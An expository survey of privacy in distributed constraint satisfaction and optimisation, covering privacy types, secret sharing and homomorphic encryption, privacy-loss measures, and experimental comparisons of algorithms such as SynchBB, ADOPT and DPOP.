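# Privacy in distributed constraint satisfaction and optimisation: how agents hide their preferences and what it costs

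## Distributed constraint problems and what agents want to hide

In a distributed constraint problem, several parties have to make a decision together while each holds only part of the information. Each party, or a program acting for it, is called an agent. An agent controls one or more variables, each with a short list of possible values. Constraints forbid some combinations of the variables' values or assign them a cost. The agents exchange messages to look for a combination that breaks no constraint, or one with the lowest total cost. Researchers have modelled sensor networks, vehicle routing, smart electricity grids and the allocation of airport slots this way.

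Meeting scheduling is the usual example. Yokoo, Suzuki and Hirayama (2002), in *Secure Distributed Constraint Satisfaction*, gave every participant one variable per meeting, with the possible time slots as its values. Constraints between people make everyone at the same meeting pick the same slot, and constraints between one person's variables keep that person from being in two meetings at once. Unary constraints, which apply to a single variable, represent each person's private appointments. Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2004), in *Taking DCOP to the Real World*, expressed the problem of scheduling many events at once in terms of costs.

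Formally, a distributed constraint satisfaction problem (DisCSP) consists of a set of agents, a set of variables, a finite domain of values for each variable, a rule assigning each variable to the agent that controls it, and a set of constraints. A constraint covers some of the variables and maps each combination of their values to true or false. A solution gives every variable a value so that every constraint comes out true. The distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP) replaces true and false with numbers. Each constraint f now maps a combination of values to a non-negative cost, or to a special mark for "forbidden", and the aim is the assignment x that minimises the sum

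F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₖ(x),

where each term depends only on the variables that its constraint covers. A DisCSP is then a DCOP whose only costs are 0 and "forbidden". The survey by Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, adds the standard picture, the constraint graph, with a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a constraint. Most of the literature keeps things simple by giving each agent exactly one variable, so that nodes and agents coincide. Finding the optimum is NP-hard. Trying everything takes dⁿ steps for n variables with d values each, which is ten billion for ten variables with ten values.

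There are a few reasons not to give a distributed constraint problem to a single solver. Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues (1998), in *The Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problem*, pointed out that the knowledge is already spread among the agents, and that an agent may hold its share as a complicated internal function, which it would have to translate into a table before anyone else could use it. They added that in some applications people do not want to gather the information in one place, for security or privacy reasons. Privacy has become the main reason, because the case for speed looks weak. Grinshpoun, in *When You Say (DCOP) Privacy, What Do You Mean?* (2012), observed that until shortly before then there had been no evidence that distributed algorithms ran faster than the best centralised ones, and that the newer algorithms which did compete on speed did not necessarily leave the variables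 with their original owners.

Distribution alone protects little privacy, because agents reveal much of the problem in their messages even though no single solver holds all of it. In an ordinary distributed search, agents propose and reject values until they satisfy all the constraints. When scheduling a meeting, a participant who proposes Tuesday at ten reveals that they are free then, and one who declines reveals a conflict, such as a private appointment or another meeting. Some algorithms run faster by letting one agent collect and solve the subproblems of a whole group, but that agent then sees information the others would otherwise have kept private.

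### Ann, Ben and Cho

An example with three people and two options each is enough to show most of what can leak. Ann, Ben and Cho each choose 1 or 2 (morning or afternoon, say). Ann and Ben share a constraint, and so do Ben and Cho. Ann and Cho have no reason to know of each other. They share no constraint, so the constraint graph is a chain with Ben in the middle.

| Pair of values | Ann–Ben cost (Ann's value first) | Ben–Cho cost (Ben's value first) |
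|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2, 2 | 6 | 8 |

The lowest-cost of the eight joint choices is Ann 2, Ben 1, Cho 2, with a cost of 2 + 3 = 5. The highest cost is 14. The satisfaction version allows only pairs that cost at most 3. Ann and Ben may then pick (1, 2) or (2, 1), and Ben and Cho may pick only (1, 2), so the same assignment is the only solution.

If only the Ann–Ben constraint counted, Ann would take 1 and Ben 2, the lowest-cost entry in their table. But with Ben at 2, the Ben–Cho constraint costs at least 7, which brings the total to at least 8. Any algorithm that finds the optimal solution must therefore move Ann from 1 to 2 because of costs in the Ben–Cho table, which she is not supposed to see.

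In the satisfaction version, Ann tries 1. The only value Ben can combine with it is 2, which is incompatible with all of Cho's values, so Ben refuses. Ann knows her own constraint with Ben allows (1, 2), so she concludes that something else keeps him from choosing 2, perhaps a private appointment or a constraint with a person she has never heard of. She could not have learned this from the solution alone, because they could have settled on Ann 2 and Ben 1 even without that restriction.

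### Four kinds of privacy

What counts as a leak depends on what each agent knows at the start. Léauté and Faltings (2013), in *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making*, use the field's most common assumptions. An agent knows only the agents it shares constraints with (its neighbours). Only a variable's owner and the owner's neighbours know that the variable exists and what values it can take. The agents whose variables a constraint covers know that constraint completely, and other agents know nothing about it, including whether it exists. Under these assumptions, Ben knows the whole three-person problem from the start, so the aim is to limit what Ann and Cho can learn about each other's side. Léauté and Faltings sort what agents might learn into four kinds.

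Agent privacy means that no agent discovers the identity, or even the existence, of an agent that is not its neighbour. Léauté and Faltings give the case of a chief executive who has to schedule one meeting with a journalist and another with the head of a rival company. If the journalist learns who else is in the problem, the journalist may guess at a merger. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cho, Ann must not find out that Cho takes part, so the two can never exchange messages directly. This rules out many algorithms that pass a partial solution down a line of agents. Ann could still learn about Cho if Ben sent her a table with a column headed "Cho".

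Topology privacy covers the shape of the constraint graph. No agent should discover variables, constraints or cycles that don't involve its own variable. This matters to airlines bidding for airport slots, because the existence of a constraint between an airline and an airport reveals a planned route. In our example, Ann must not learn that Ben has a second constraint. In a chain this short, that is almost the same as agent privacy, since Ben's second constraint must involve another agent. The two differ in a triangle. If Ann also shared a constraint with Cho, she would be allowed to know of Cho, but topology privacy would still hide the constraint between Ben and Cho from her. She might notice that she is on a cycle, which the definition allows, but she should not learn its length.

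Constraint privacy, which is what most of the literature means by privacy, requires that no agent learn the contents of a constraint that does not involve its own variable. Ann must therefore not learn any of the four Ben–Cho costs. This is easy to break. Suppose Ben works out the best possible total for each of Ann's options and sends her the results, 8 if she picks 1 and 5 if she picks 2. Ann can see from her own table that when she picks 2, her constraint with Ben costs 2 or 6. A total of 5 is possible only with the 2, so she learns that the lowest Ben–Cho cost when Ben picks 1 is exactly 3. She can also infer from the total of 8 that the Ben–Cho cost is at least 7 when Ben picks 2, since otherwise she could have got a total below 8 by picking 1. The true minimum in that case is 7.

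Decision privacy means that no agent learns the value of another agent's variable in the chosen solution. In the example, Cho should not learn that Ann ended up with 2. Meetings allow only partial decision privacy, because the people attending have to know the time, though they may well want to keep it from everyone else. Léauté and Faltings define decision privacy for the final solution, while Grinshpoun's "assignment privacy" also covers the values that agents try before reaching it. The wider definition is more useful, because a value that Ann tried and had to abandon may reveal as much as the one she kept.

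Grinshpoun adds two kinds of privacy to this list. Domain privacy covers which values an agent could choose, and algorithmic privacy covers an agent that quietly departs from the agreed procedure. For example, an agent that incurs a small penalty each time it changes its value may change it less often than the group agreed, and want to hide this from the others. In *Privacy of Existence of Secrets*, Silaghi, Silaghi and Mandiau (2019) ask how an agent can hide the fact that it has a secret. Algorithms that protect privacy by cryptography mostly work with the four kinds above.

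### What the answer gives away by itself

Léauté and Faltings use the term semi-private information for whatever an agent can infer from its initial knowledge and the values of its own variables in the solution. For example, if two neighbours must choose different colours and only two colours exist, each knows the other's colour as soon as it knows its own. No protocol can prevent such inferences without withholding the solution, so Léauté and Faltings leave semi-private information out of their guarantees.

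Ann's share of the optimal answer is the single number 2. She can tell from it that Ben has 1, because if Ben had 2 she could switch to 1 and save 5, and the answer would not be optimal. On her own side, the cost is at least 2 if Ben chooses 1 and at least 1 if he chooses 2, a difference of 1 in favour of 2. Since the optimum still has Ben at 1, the part of the problem that Ann cannot see must favour 1 by at least 1. The true gap is 4, between best costs of 3 and 7. The two totals in the earlier message revealed more, since Ann could work out the 3 exactly and the 7 as a lower bound. A private algorithm can only hope to hide what goes beyond the gap of "at least 1", because the optimal answer itself reveals that much.

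The 2002 paper by Yokoo and colleagues had already turned the same idea into a test, which compares an algorithm with an oracle that gives each agent only its own part of the solution. The algorithm leaks nothing if, after running it, each agent gives every possible assignment of the other variables the same probability as it would after hearing from the oracle. Ben's refusal to Ann passes this test. Once the oracle gives Ann the value 2, she can infer from her own constraint that Ben has 1, so the refusal changes none of her probabilities, even though she learns from it that something she cannot see keeps Ben from choosing 2. If her constraint had also allowed (2, 2), the oracle's answer would have left both of Ben's values possible, and the refusal would have failed the test by ruling out 2.

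Whether the solution alone reveals too much depends on the problem. In a large problem, an agent's own value may reveal little about agents several steps away. In a small one, or when the same people repeatedly solve similar problems, the solutions can reveal much of someone's preferences, and protecting them then means adding noise to the solution itself (solution privacy). One can also try to measure how much information leaks beyond what the solution reveals, instead of asking only whether any does.

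### Secrets between neighbours

So far Ben has been allowed to see the whole constraint. The standard model assumes this because it treats a constraint as one table that gives the cost the two agents jointly incur for each pair of values. In the algorithms of the 1998 paper, one neighbour announces a value and the other checks it against the constraint, and which one checks can change as priorities change. The paper therefore assumes, for simplicity, that both agents know the whole table. An agent that wants to keep something private has to put it in a unary constraint on its own variable, where no other agent can see it.

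This works badly when two people feel differently about the same outcome. Grinshpoun, Grubshtein and colleagues (2014), in *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, observe that this is the ordinary state of affairs: people at the same meeting get different things out of it and prefer different times and places. Suppose the Ann–Ben costs come about like this:

| Ann, Ben | Ann's own cost | Ben's own cost | Sum |
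|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The simplest way to get back to the standard model is to add Ann's and Ben's columns and show both people the sums. Ben can then subtract his own column from the sums to recover every entry in Ann's. When a constraint involves only two people, sharing the sums reveals each person's preferences to the other.

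Adding unary constraints, which put a fixed cost on each of an agent's options, does not solve the problem. Ann prefers option 2 to option 1 if Ben picks 1, and option 1 to option 2 if Ben picks 2, so fixed costs on her options cannot express her preferences. Nor can each person's cost be written as a common table plus a private cost for each of their own options. Subtracting Ben's cost from Ann's in each row cancels the common table. The first two rows then require Ben's private cost for option 2 to be 2 higher than for option 1, while the last two require it to be 2 lower. Grinshpoun and colleagues prove the general statement the same way, with a set of equations that has no solution.

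"Private events as variables", a technique from Maheswaran and colleagues, keeps each agent's costs inside its own part of the problem. Each agent holds a private copy of every neighbour's variable, and strict equality constraints tie the copies to the originals. Ann's costs then link her variable to her own copy of Ben's, and any ordinary DCOP algorithm can in principle run on the result. The copies make the problem larger, so two agents with two options each have 16 combinations instead of 4. They also stop local search from working when it changes one variable at a time, because any single change breaks an equality constraint and every consistent assignment looks like a local optimum. Léauté and Faltings add that copies can hurt decision privacy. Ann's copy of Ben's variable ends up holding Ben's decision.

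Grinshpoun and colleagues instead change the model. In an asymmetric DCOP, a constraint maps each pair of values to two costs, one for each agent, and each agent knows only its own. Unlike players in a game, the agents still cooperate to minimise the sum of everyone's costs, even when the best joint answer is bad for them personally. The 2002 paper already used a counterpart for satisfaction problems, in which two neighbours may each know a different part of the constraint between them.

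This creates a privacy goal that the four kinds do not cover, since constraint privacy as Léauté and Faltings define it only protects a constraint's table from agents outside that constraint. Grinshpoun calls that external constraint privacy, and uses internal constraint privacy to mean hiding one's costs from the neighbour who shares the constraint. According to Grinshpoun, internal privacy matters more once payoffs differ, because people then worry mainly about those they share a constraint with and less about strangers elsewhere in the graph.

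An agent that holds its own costs can still reveal them. Grinshpoun traced a simple search algorithm through each of the two approaches, in problems where every cost is 0 or 1. With private copies, the first of three agents sends the second a partial solution and a running total, which is the sum of two of the first agent's private costs. If the total is 0 or 2, the second agent knows both costs exactly. In an asymmetric DCOP with four agents, the third sees the total rise by 4 when only five costs could have contributed, so it knows that four of the five are 1. Algorithms that summarise costs and pass them on reveal private information even sooner. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *AsymDPOP* that existing algorithms of this kind would have parent agents give their private cost functions to their children. Their own algorithm avoids this by postponing the step that needs the functions,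 but this makes the tables much larger, so they also had to find ways to save memory.

### Who might be looking

A privacy guarantee means little unless we know which opponents it holds against. Lindell's *Secure Multiparty Computation*, an overview of protocols for jointly computing a function of private inputs, considers attackers, either outsiders or some of the participants, who may want to learn secrets or make the result incorrect. Its privacy requirement is that "parties should learn their output and nothing else", which is close to the oracle test.

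Work on distributed constraints nearly always assumes semi-honest agents (also called "honest but curious"), who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A malicious agent may do anything, such as send a false number to see how the others react, and defending against that takes more resources. Léauté and Faltings point out that a semi-honest agent could still enter false constraints in the hope of a better deal. They treat this as a separate question and think the temptation is limited, because an agent that claims to be more flexible than it is may get a solution it cannot use, and one that claims to be less flexible may leave the group with no solution.

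A protocol that withstands every curious agent acting alone may still fail when two agents collude by pooling their messages. Many protocols therefore assume an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the agents collude. With three agents, this allows for one curious agent acting alone. Two agents get no protection under this assumption, since one curious agent is already half of the group. If agents can communicate over private channels, they can compute any function with perfect secrecy as long as fewer than half of them collude in the semi-honest case, or fewer than a third in the malicious case.

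None of this restricts Ben, who is entitled to hold the Ben–Cho table. No cryptography can stop him from revealing it to Ann.

### Secret sharing

The first of the two main tools is Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme for splitting a secret number into pieces. *Privacy Preserving Solution of DCOPs by Local Search* (Goldklang, Grinshpoun and Tassa, 2025) describes it in the form that constraint solvers use. To share a secret among n agents so that any t of them can restore it, the holder picks a random polynomial of degree at most t − 1 whose constant term is the secret, and gives agent number h the polynomial's value at h. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime.

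Ben and Cho incur a cost of 7 when Ben picks 2 and Cho picks 1. Cho splits this cost into shares using the polynomial 7 + 3x modulo 11, where the 3 is random. Ann gets the value at x = 1, which is 10. Ben gets the value at x = 2, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11. Cho keeps the value at x = 3, which is 16, or 5 modulo 11. Any two shares are enough to recover the cost, because two points determine a line. From Ann's and Ben's shares, the slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the value at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7. One share alone reveals nothing about the cost, because Ann's 10, for example, is compatible with any secret from 0 to 10, each with its own slope, and all slopes were equally likely.

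Adding secrets takes no communication. Let Ann share the cost 1, which she and Ben pay at (1, 2), with the polynomial 1 + 4x. The shares are 5, 9 and 2. Each person adds the two shares in hand:

- Ann: 10 + 5 = 15, which is 4
- Ben: 2 + 9 = 11, which is 0
- Cho: 5 + 2 = 7

These lie on the line 8 + 7x, and any two of them restore 8, the total cost of Ann 1, Ben 2, Cho 1. Nobody has sent a message and nobody has learned the total. Adding or multiplying by a number that everyone knows is just as easy. (The modulus is too small for real use, incidentally. The most expensive assignment costs 14, which would come back as 3 and beat the true optimum. In practice one picks a prime larger than any possible total.)

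Multiplying two secrets is harder. If each person multiplies their two shares, the results are 6, 7 and 10, which encode the right product, 7 × 1 = 7. But they lie on a curve of degree two, 7 + 9x + x², so restoring the secret takes three shares instead of two. Ann's and Ben's shares alone would give 5. Another multiplication would require four shares, and there are only three people. The agents therefore have to exchange messages after each multiplication to get new shares that lie on a line and encode the same secret. Satisfaction problems need many multiplications, because if 1 means allowed and 0 means forbidden, an assignment is a solution when the product over all constraints is 1.

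Comparing totals also takes work. The shares look random and wrap around at 11, so their size doesn't show which total is larger. Ann's share of the total 8 is 4, while her share of the total 5 would be 9 if the random slope happened to be 4. Goldklang and colleagues use published protocols for both operations, in which the agents exchange messages and end up with shares of the result. For a comparison, the result is 1 or 0. A DCOP solver adds costs and then looks for the smallest total. The additions create very little overhead, so most of it comes from the search for the minimum.

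### Adding under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on numbers without being able to read them. Yokoo, Suzuki and Hirayama used the ElGamal scheme, in which everyone knows a prime p and a base g. The owner of the key picks a secret s and publishes y = gˢ. To encrypt a message M, anyone can pick a random r and compute the pair (gʳ, yʳM). The owner decrypts a pair (A, B) as B/Aˢ. Multiplying two encrypted messages, first part by first part and second by second, gives a pair that decrypts to the product of the messages.

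To add costs by multiplying messages, each agent encrypts 2 to the power of its cost, since multiplying powers of 2 adds the exponents. Let p = 23, g = 2 and s = 3, so that y = 8. Ann encrypts her cost of 2 with Ben as 2² = 4, using r = 1, and gets (2, 4 × 8) = (2, 9) modulo 23. Cho encrypts the cost of 3 with Ben as 2³ = 8, using r = 2, and gets (4, 8 × 64) = (4, 6). Someone who knows neither the costs nor the key multiplies the pairs and gets (8, 54) = (8, 8). The owner of the key computes 8³ = 6 modulo 23, then 8/6 = 9, and looks up which power of 2 equals 9 modulo 23. It is 2⁵, so the owner learns that the total is 5, the cost of the optimal assignment, without seeing either individual cost.

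The last step is a search through possible exponents, which is quick if costs are small. Because r is random, encrypting the same cost twice gives two pairs that look unrelated. Without r, an onlooker could encrypt every likely cost and compare the results with the encrypted one.

Unlike secret sharing, encryption works between two parties and does not need an honest majority, but its secrecy depends on the limits of an opponent's computing power. A lone share reveals nothing even to an opponent with unlimited computing power, whereas an ElGamal pair is safe only as long as nobody can efficiently recover s from gˢ. Recovering s is easy for p = 23 and believed infeasible for ordinary computers when p has thousands of bits. The key holder can also decrypt any individual cost it receives, so a protocol must either ensure that the key holder sees only sums or divide the key. The simplest way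 to divide it is for one party to choose s₁ and the other s₂, with s₁ + s₂ as the working key, so that neither can decrypt anything without the other.

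## How much ordinary distributed search gives away

Secret sharing and encryption slow a search down, and whether they are worth the delay depends on how much the agents would reveal without them. When agents schedule meetings, their answers directly reveal free slots and conflicts. Wallace and Freuder's *Constraint-based reasoning and privacy/efficiency tradeoffs in multi-agent problem solving* shows that agents can also draw conclusions from messages that contain nothing explicitly private. For instance, if Ann accepts a ten o'clock meeting in one city, the others can infer that she has no meeting at eleven in a distant one.

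The first experiments on this privacy loss, in 2001, counted the values that agents revealed. A year later, Silaghi and Faltings, in *A Comparison of Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Techniques with respect to Privacy*, let each agent rate how much it would lose by revealing each fact, and leave the search when the next revelation would lose it more than a solution is worth. These losses can't just be added up, because facts revealed together can imply others. If everyone knows that Ann is free in exactly one of three slots, she reveals her whole calendar by refusing two of them.

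When agents put a value on keeping each conflict private, one algorithm may succeed where another fails. In one published example, slightly simplified here, Ann, Ben and Cho must agree on a slot, and neither Ben nor Cho can make the first two. Ben would rather quit than admit his conflict in the first slot, and Cho would rather quit than admit the conflict in the second. If an algorithm asks Ben before Cho, Ben quits at once. If it asks both in parallel, Ben can wait for Cho to refuse the first slot, Cho can wait for Ben to refuse the second, and the search moves on to a slot that suits everyone.

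### Valuations of Possible States

Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005), in *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*, proposed a more general framework, which the same researchers expanded in *Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning* (2006). It has three parts. Agent i's private information is one state out of a set of possible states, such as one of all the calendars Ann might have. Every other agent holds a probability distribution over those states and revises it as messages arrive. Finally, a valuation function Vᵢ expresses how content agent i is with what the others believe. The privacy loss is the drop in that value:

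loss = Vᵢ(beliefs before) − Vᵢ(beliefs after).

The function is specific to the person being observed, and people may differ in what they want others to know. When colleagues order lunch together, one may prefer to hide which restaurants they like, while a vegetarian may want everyone to know that they don't eat meat.

Suppose Ann has four slots and Ben knows nothing about her calendar, so he gives each slot a 0.5 chance of being free. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, a test of language-model assistants, use a version of VPS that adds up how far the observer's belief about each slot has moved:

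loss = |b₁ − 0.5| + |b₂ − 0.5| + |b₃ − 0.5| + |b₄ − 0.5|.

Ben proposes slot 1 and Ann refuses, so his belief that she is free in that slot falls from 0.5 to 0. He proposes slot 2 and she accepts, so his belief that she is free in slot 2 rises from 0.5 to 1. Each answer changes one belief by 0.5, so Ann's total privacy loss is 1.0 out of a possible 2.0.

Ben's proposals also reveal information. A proposal is good evidence, though not proof, that he is free, and Zou and colleagues set the belief after one at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.745. Ben therefore loses 0.245 of privacy with each proposal, about half of what Ann loses with a definite answer.

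Other valuation functions look at the calendar as a whole. Four slots, each free or busy, make 16 possible calendars. Maheswaran and colleagues consider a linear function, which counts the states an observer has not yet ruled out, and a guessing function, the probability that an observer who picks one of the remaining states at random gets it wrong. A third uses entropy, the logarithm of the number of remaining states. They rescale each so that 0 means no loss and 1 means that the observer knows everything. Here is what three different leaks would cost Ann:

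| Measure | Refuses one slot (8 calendars left) | Refuses one, accepts another (4 left) | Mentions that she has exactly two free slots (6 left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot by slot, as a share of 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Linear | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Guessing | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Entropy | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Ann's privacy loss from the middle leak ranges from 0.20 to 0.80, depending on the function. The ranking of the leaks also changes. Measured slot by slot, her remark that exactly two slots are free is harmless, because each slot still has an even chance of being free. By the other three measures, it is worse than a refusal. The remark also makes later answers more revealing. Once Ben knows that one slot is busy and another is free, he knows that exactly one of the other two is free, so one more answer reveals her whole calendar.

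Each function can be defended, but the linear one treats going from 1,000 possible states to 999 as the same loss as going from two to one, which few people would accept. The guessing function barely rises until few states remain: an observer who starts with 10,000 states has to narrow them down to 20 before the loss reaches 5 per cent. With entropy, every halving of the possibilities is the same loss. Franzin, Rossi, Freuder and Wallace had already used it for meetings in which each person rates every combination of time and place on a ten-point scale. Cutting ten possible ratings down to five loses one bit of privacy, and finding the exact rating loses about 3.3.

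A measure of privacy loss also has to specify which observers count. The entropy measure for meetings assumed that all the other agents pool what they know. An earlier measure by Silaghi and Mitra, which VPS can also express, is the size of the smallest coalition that can work out an agent's costs exactly. Lee, Mak and Shi later studied other ways of combining individual agents' losses into one figure, in *A General Privacy Loss Aggregation Framework for Distributed Constraint Reasoning*.

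### Two meetings, three people

Maheswaran and colleagues used VPS to test the main argument for distributed solving, that it protects privacy better than handing the problem to one agent. Three agents had to schedule two meetings, one with all three and one with only two. Each agent's secret was its cost for giving up each time slot. The researchers varied the number of slots and the number of cost levels from three to seven, so each agent had between 27 and 823,543 possible states. They drew the costs at random, ran ten cases per setting for each of two agent orderings, and assumed that everyone knew the constraint graph and what each meeting was worth.

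The central solver's privacy loss can be calculated without an experiment. Each of the three agents has two observers, so the group can lose six units of privacy. Two agents send everything to the third, so the group loses two units, or 1/3 of the total. With N agents the loss is 1/N. It is the same under every valuation function, because each observer learns either everything or nothing.

Both distributed algorithms did worse. In OptAPO, agents first send their constraints to their neighbours. In this problem, that exposes one agent to both of the others and each of them to it, so the privacy loss is at least 4/6, twice the central solver's. In synchronous branch and bound (SynchBB), the agents form a chain. Each picks a value and passes the partial solution and its running total down the chain, and the last agent sends the complete total back up. The agents drop any partial solution that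 can no longer beat the best total so far. SynchBB's privacy loss was between about 0.45 and 0.9 by every measure except guessing over whole schedules, which Maheswaran and colleagues thought the easiest to dismiss.

SynchBB leaks this much because agents can easily infer each other's valuations from its totals. Suppose a meeting is worth 5 to each participant and Cho is last in the chain. If Cho reports a net gain of 2 for a slot, Ben can infer that Cho values keeping that slot free at 3. The search then moves to the next slot, which gives Ben another equation. Totals also travel down the chain, so Cho can make similar inferences about the people above.

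The measures differed on the trend in privacy loss as well as its size. As the number of cost levels rose from three to seven, SynchBB's loss rose from 0.7 to 0.9 by the linear measure but fell from about 0.65 to 0.55 by a guessing measure. A conclusion about how privacy changes with problem size could therefore depend on which measure was reported.

An average with equal weights also does not reflect how much an agent trusts each observer. An agent that trusts its neighbours but not the central solver might still prefer OptAPO.

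### Whose costs are in the total?

SynchBB and OptAPO were not the strongest algorithms available. *Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms* (Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with two of the most efficient, ADOPT and DPOP. This draft led to *Analysis of Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Greenstadt, Pearce and Tambe, 2006). In ADOPT, agents work at the same time without waiting for each other, and each message carries a single value or a single cost. In DPOP, each agent sends its parent one table of best totals, like Ben's message to Ann with the 8 and the 5. The comparison also included SynchID, which searches much as ADOPT does but has the agents take turns along a chain, and a version of SynchBB that passes on fewer values.

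The test covered seven small scheduling problems with three or four agents, again with ten runs per setting. Four agents with seven slots would have required each observer to track over a billion states, so the larger problems were limited to four slots or five cost levels. Privacy loss under the central solver is 0.33 with three agents and 0.25 with four. Measured by slot-by-slot entropy, ADOPT and DPOP lost about half as much or less. ADOPT lost less than the central solver in all seven problems and DPOP in six, while SynchBB was again the worst and often lost more than the central solver. Greenstadt and colleagues attribute this to SynchBB sending costs in both directions, whereas ADOPT and DPOP send them only upwards.

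ADOPT leaked less than SynchID because an agent that receives a total from lower in the tree often can't tell how many people's costs it includes. The researchers had expected ADOPT to leak more because it sends many messages. Suppose each cost is 1, 2 or 3 and Ann receives a message implying that some costs add up to 6. If she knows that two people contributed, both costs must be 3. If three people may have contributed, seven other combinations are possible, and any one person's cost could be 1, 2 or 3.

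ADOPT loses more privacy when observers know who contributed to each message. When Greenstadt and colleagues assumed this in a three-agent problem with three slots and three cost levels, ADOPT's loss rose from 0.18 to 0.28, close to the central solver's 0.33. SynchID lost 0.22. An ordinary programming choice can reveal the number of contributors. ADOPT minimises costs, so a programmer might convert the rewards in a scheduling problem into costs by subtracting each one from a large constant. If the constant is 1,000 and a total comes to 2,988, three rewards went into it.

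Maheswaran and colleagues (2006) generalise the point, finding that distribution alone protects privacy no better than a central solver does. For distribution to protect better, agents must also be uncertain about the constraint graph. An agent that knows the graph knows whose costs can be in a total, and can treat the total as an equation in those costs. Topology privacy, which looked like a separate concern in the example of the airline's planned route, therefore helps to protect costs too.

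In the problems tested, DPOP lost more privacy on trees than on chains, although trees make it fast. If Ben and Cho each report directly to Ann, she sees their totals separately, whereas in a chain she sees only the sum. An agent's position matters even more than the shape of the graph. In the chains, the top agent never lost any privacy and the bottom agent lost the most, so a group with an average loss of 0.18 can include an agent that lost considerably more.

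Distribution looks better if the concern is that one participant will learn too much. Greenstadt and colleagues also used a measure that counts only what the best-informed agent learned. A central solver always scores 1 on this measure because it holds all the information, and every distributed algorithm scored lower, including SynchBB.

### What the averages leave out

All these figures depend on how much the observers can infer. Greenstadt and colleagues first used a fixed set of inference rules, which can only give a lower bound on the loss. For DPOP they then generated every possible combination of private costs, ran the algorithm on each, and kept the combinations that would have produced the messages an agent actually received. With three slots and three cost levels, this took several days in 2005, compared with several hours for the rules. DPOP's loss rose to about the central solver's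 level or above it. Nobody could do the same for ADOPT, because its messages depend on timing and on random starting values. Its loss of 0.18 is therefore based on one set of rules, and a more determined observer might learn more.

The results also depend on what observers believe at the start. Suppose Ben knows that Ann teaches most mornings and gives her only a 0.1 chance of being free in slot 1. If she refuses, his belief moves by 0.1, and a measure that assumes a prior of 0.5 overstates her loss fivefold. If she accepts, his belief moves by 0.9 and the measure understates her loss. Zou and colleagues found that the ranking of the systems they tested stayed the same for any prior between 0.3 and 0.7. That is reassuring for strangers, but less so for colleagues, who know each other's habits and may hold priors outside that range. The finding also leaves out links between slots. If Ann's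 appointments usually last two hours, a refusal at ten makes it more likely that she is busy at eleven.

Even with the right prior and a perfect observer, the average privacy loss over random problems doesn't guarantee any particular person's privacy. Ann may have a calendar that the messages reveal completely. A worst-case guarantee, such as differential privacy, has to hold for every calendar she might have.

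There is still a case for measuring the leaks, because the algorithms in these experiments offer no privacy guarantee and people may have reason to use them. Greenstadt and colleagues argue that cryptography can require outside servers or heavy computation, which may be unavailable or not worthwhile, and that a bound on the leak could then make cryptography unnecessary. Their own brute-force result shows that they were far from such a bound. The measurements are more reliable for comparing designs. ADOPT, DPOP and SynchID each protected privacy better than the central solver by at least half of the six valuation functions, in every problem for which Greenstadt and colleagues compared the functions. The experiments also exposed specific faults that a designer can fix, such as sending costs in both directions.

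Silaghi and Faltings make a different argument for unprotected search. An agent that answers questions one at a time can keep count of what it has revealed and stop when the total gets too high. If someone breaks a cryptographic protocol, its users cannot tell how much of their private information has been exposed.

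## Revealing less: withheld constraints, temporary lies and priced disclosure

An agent that tracks what it has revealed can also reveal less by withholding its half of a constraint, mixing false answers with true ones, or leaving the search when an answer would give away too much private information. These methods need no encryption or outside servers. The agents run an ordinary search algorithm with a few altered messages, usually building on asynchronous backtracking (ABT), described in a 1998 paper by Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues. In ABT, agents have a fixed order of priority. Each sends its value to its lower-priority neighbours, which look for values that fit. An agent that can't find one works out a nogood, a combination of other agents' values that rules out all its own options. It sends the nogood to the lowest-priority agent in the combination, which then has to change its value.

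### Half a constraint each

In ABT only the lower-ranking agent checks a constraint, so it has to know the whole table. *Distributed constraint satisfaction with partially known constraints* (Brito, Meisels and colleagues, 2008) lets each of the two agents keep its own part of the constraint. Each knows which pairs of values it can accept, and the constraint allows a pair only if both accept it.

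In their example, two agents must each place a chess piece on a 4 × 4 board so that neither piece attacks the other. One agent has a queen and the other a knight, and neither knows which piece the other has. The cells are numbered from 1 to 16, row by row. Each agent can tell which cells its own piece attacks.

The two-phase version of the algorithm checks one half of each constraint at a time. First the agents run ABT using only the lower-ranking agent's half. When the messages stop, they reverse the order and test the result against the other halves. Any agent that objects sends a nogood, and the first phase resumes. With the queen on cell 1, the knight's agent tries 2, where a knight would not attack the queen, but the queen's agent rejects it in the second phase. The same happens with 3, 4, 5 and 6. The knight's agent skips 7, where a knight would attack the queen, and both agents accept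 8.

In the one-phase version, agents send their values to neighbours above and below them, and nogoods travel in both directions, so the agents check both halves at once. They no longer need to detect the end of each phase, which is awkward when no agent sees all the messages. Brito and colleagues prove that both versions find a solution whenever one exists.

The five refusals still reveal a lot. The knight's agent knows that the other piece stands on 1, and now also that it attacks along the row, down the column and diagonally, which only a queen does. In plain ABT, though, the queen's agent would have had to reveal its whole half of the constraint before the search began.

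Both versions also show each agent's value to all its neighbours, while plain ABT shows it only to lower-priority neighbours. A third algorithm, distributed forward checking (DisFC), hides the values. Its nogoods refer to values by serial number, so an agent can recognise an outdated message without learning the value behind it. In the example, the queen's agent sends the knight's agent the cells that the queen's position leaves open to the knight (7, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 15). The knight's agent picks 7, receives one refusal, and moves to 8.

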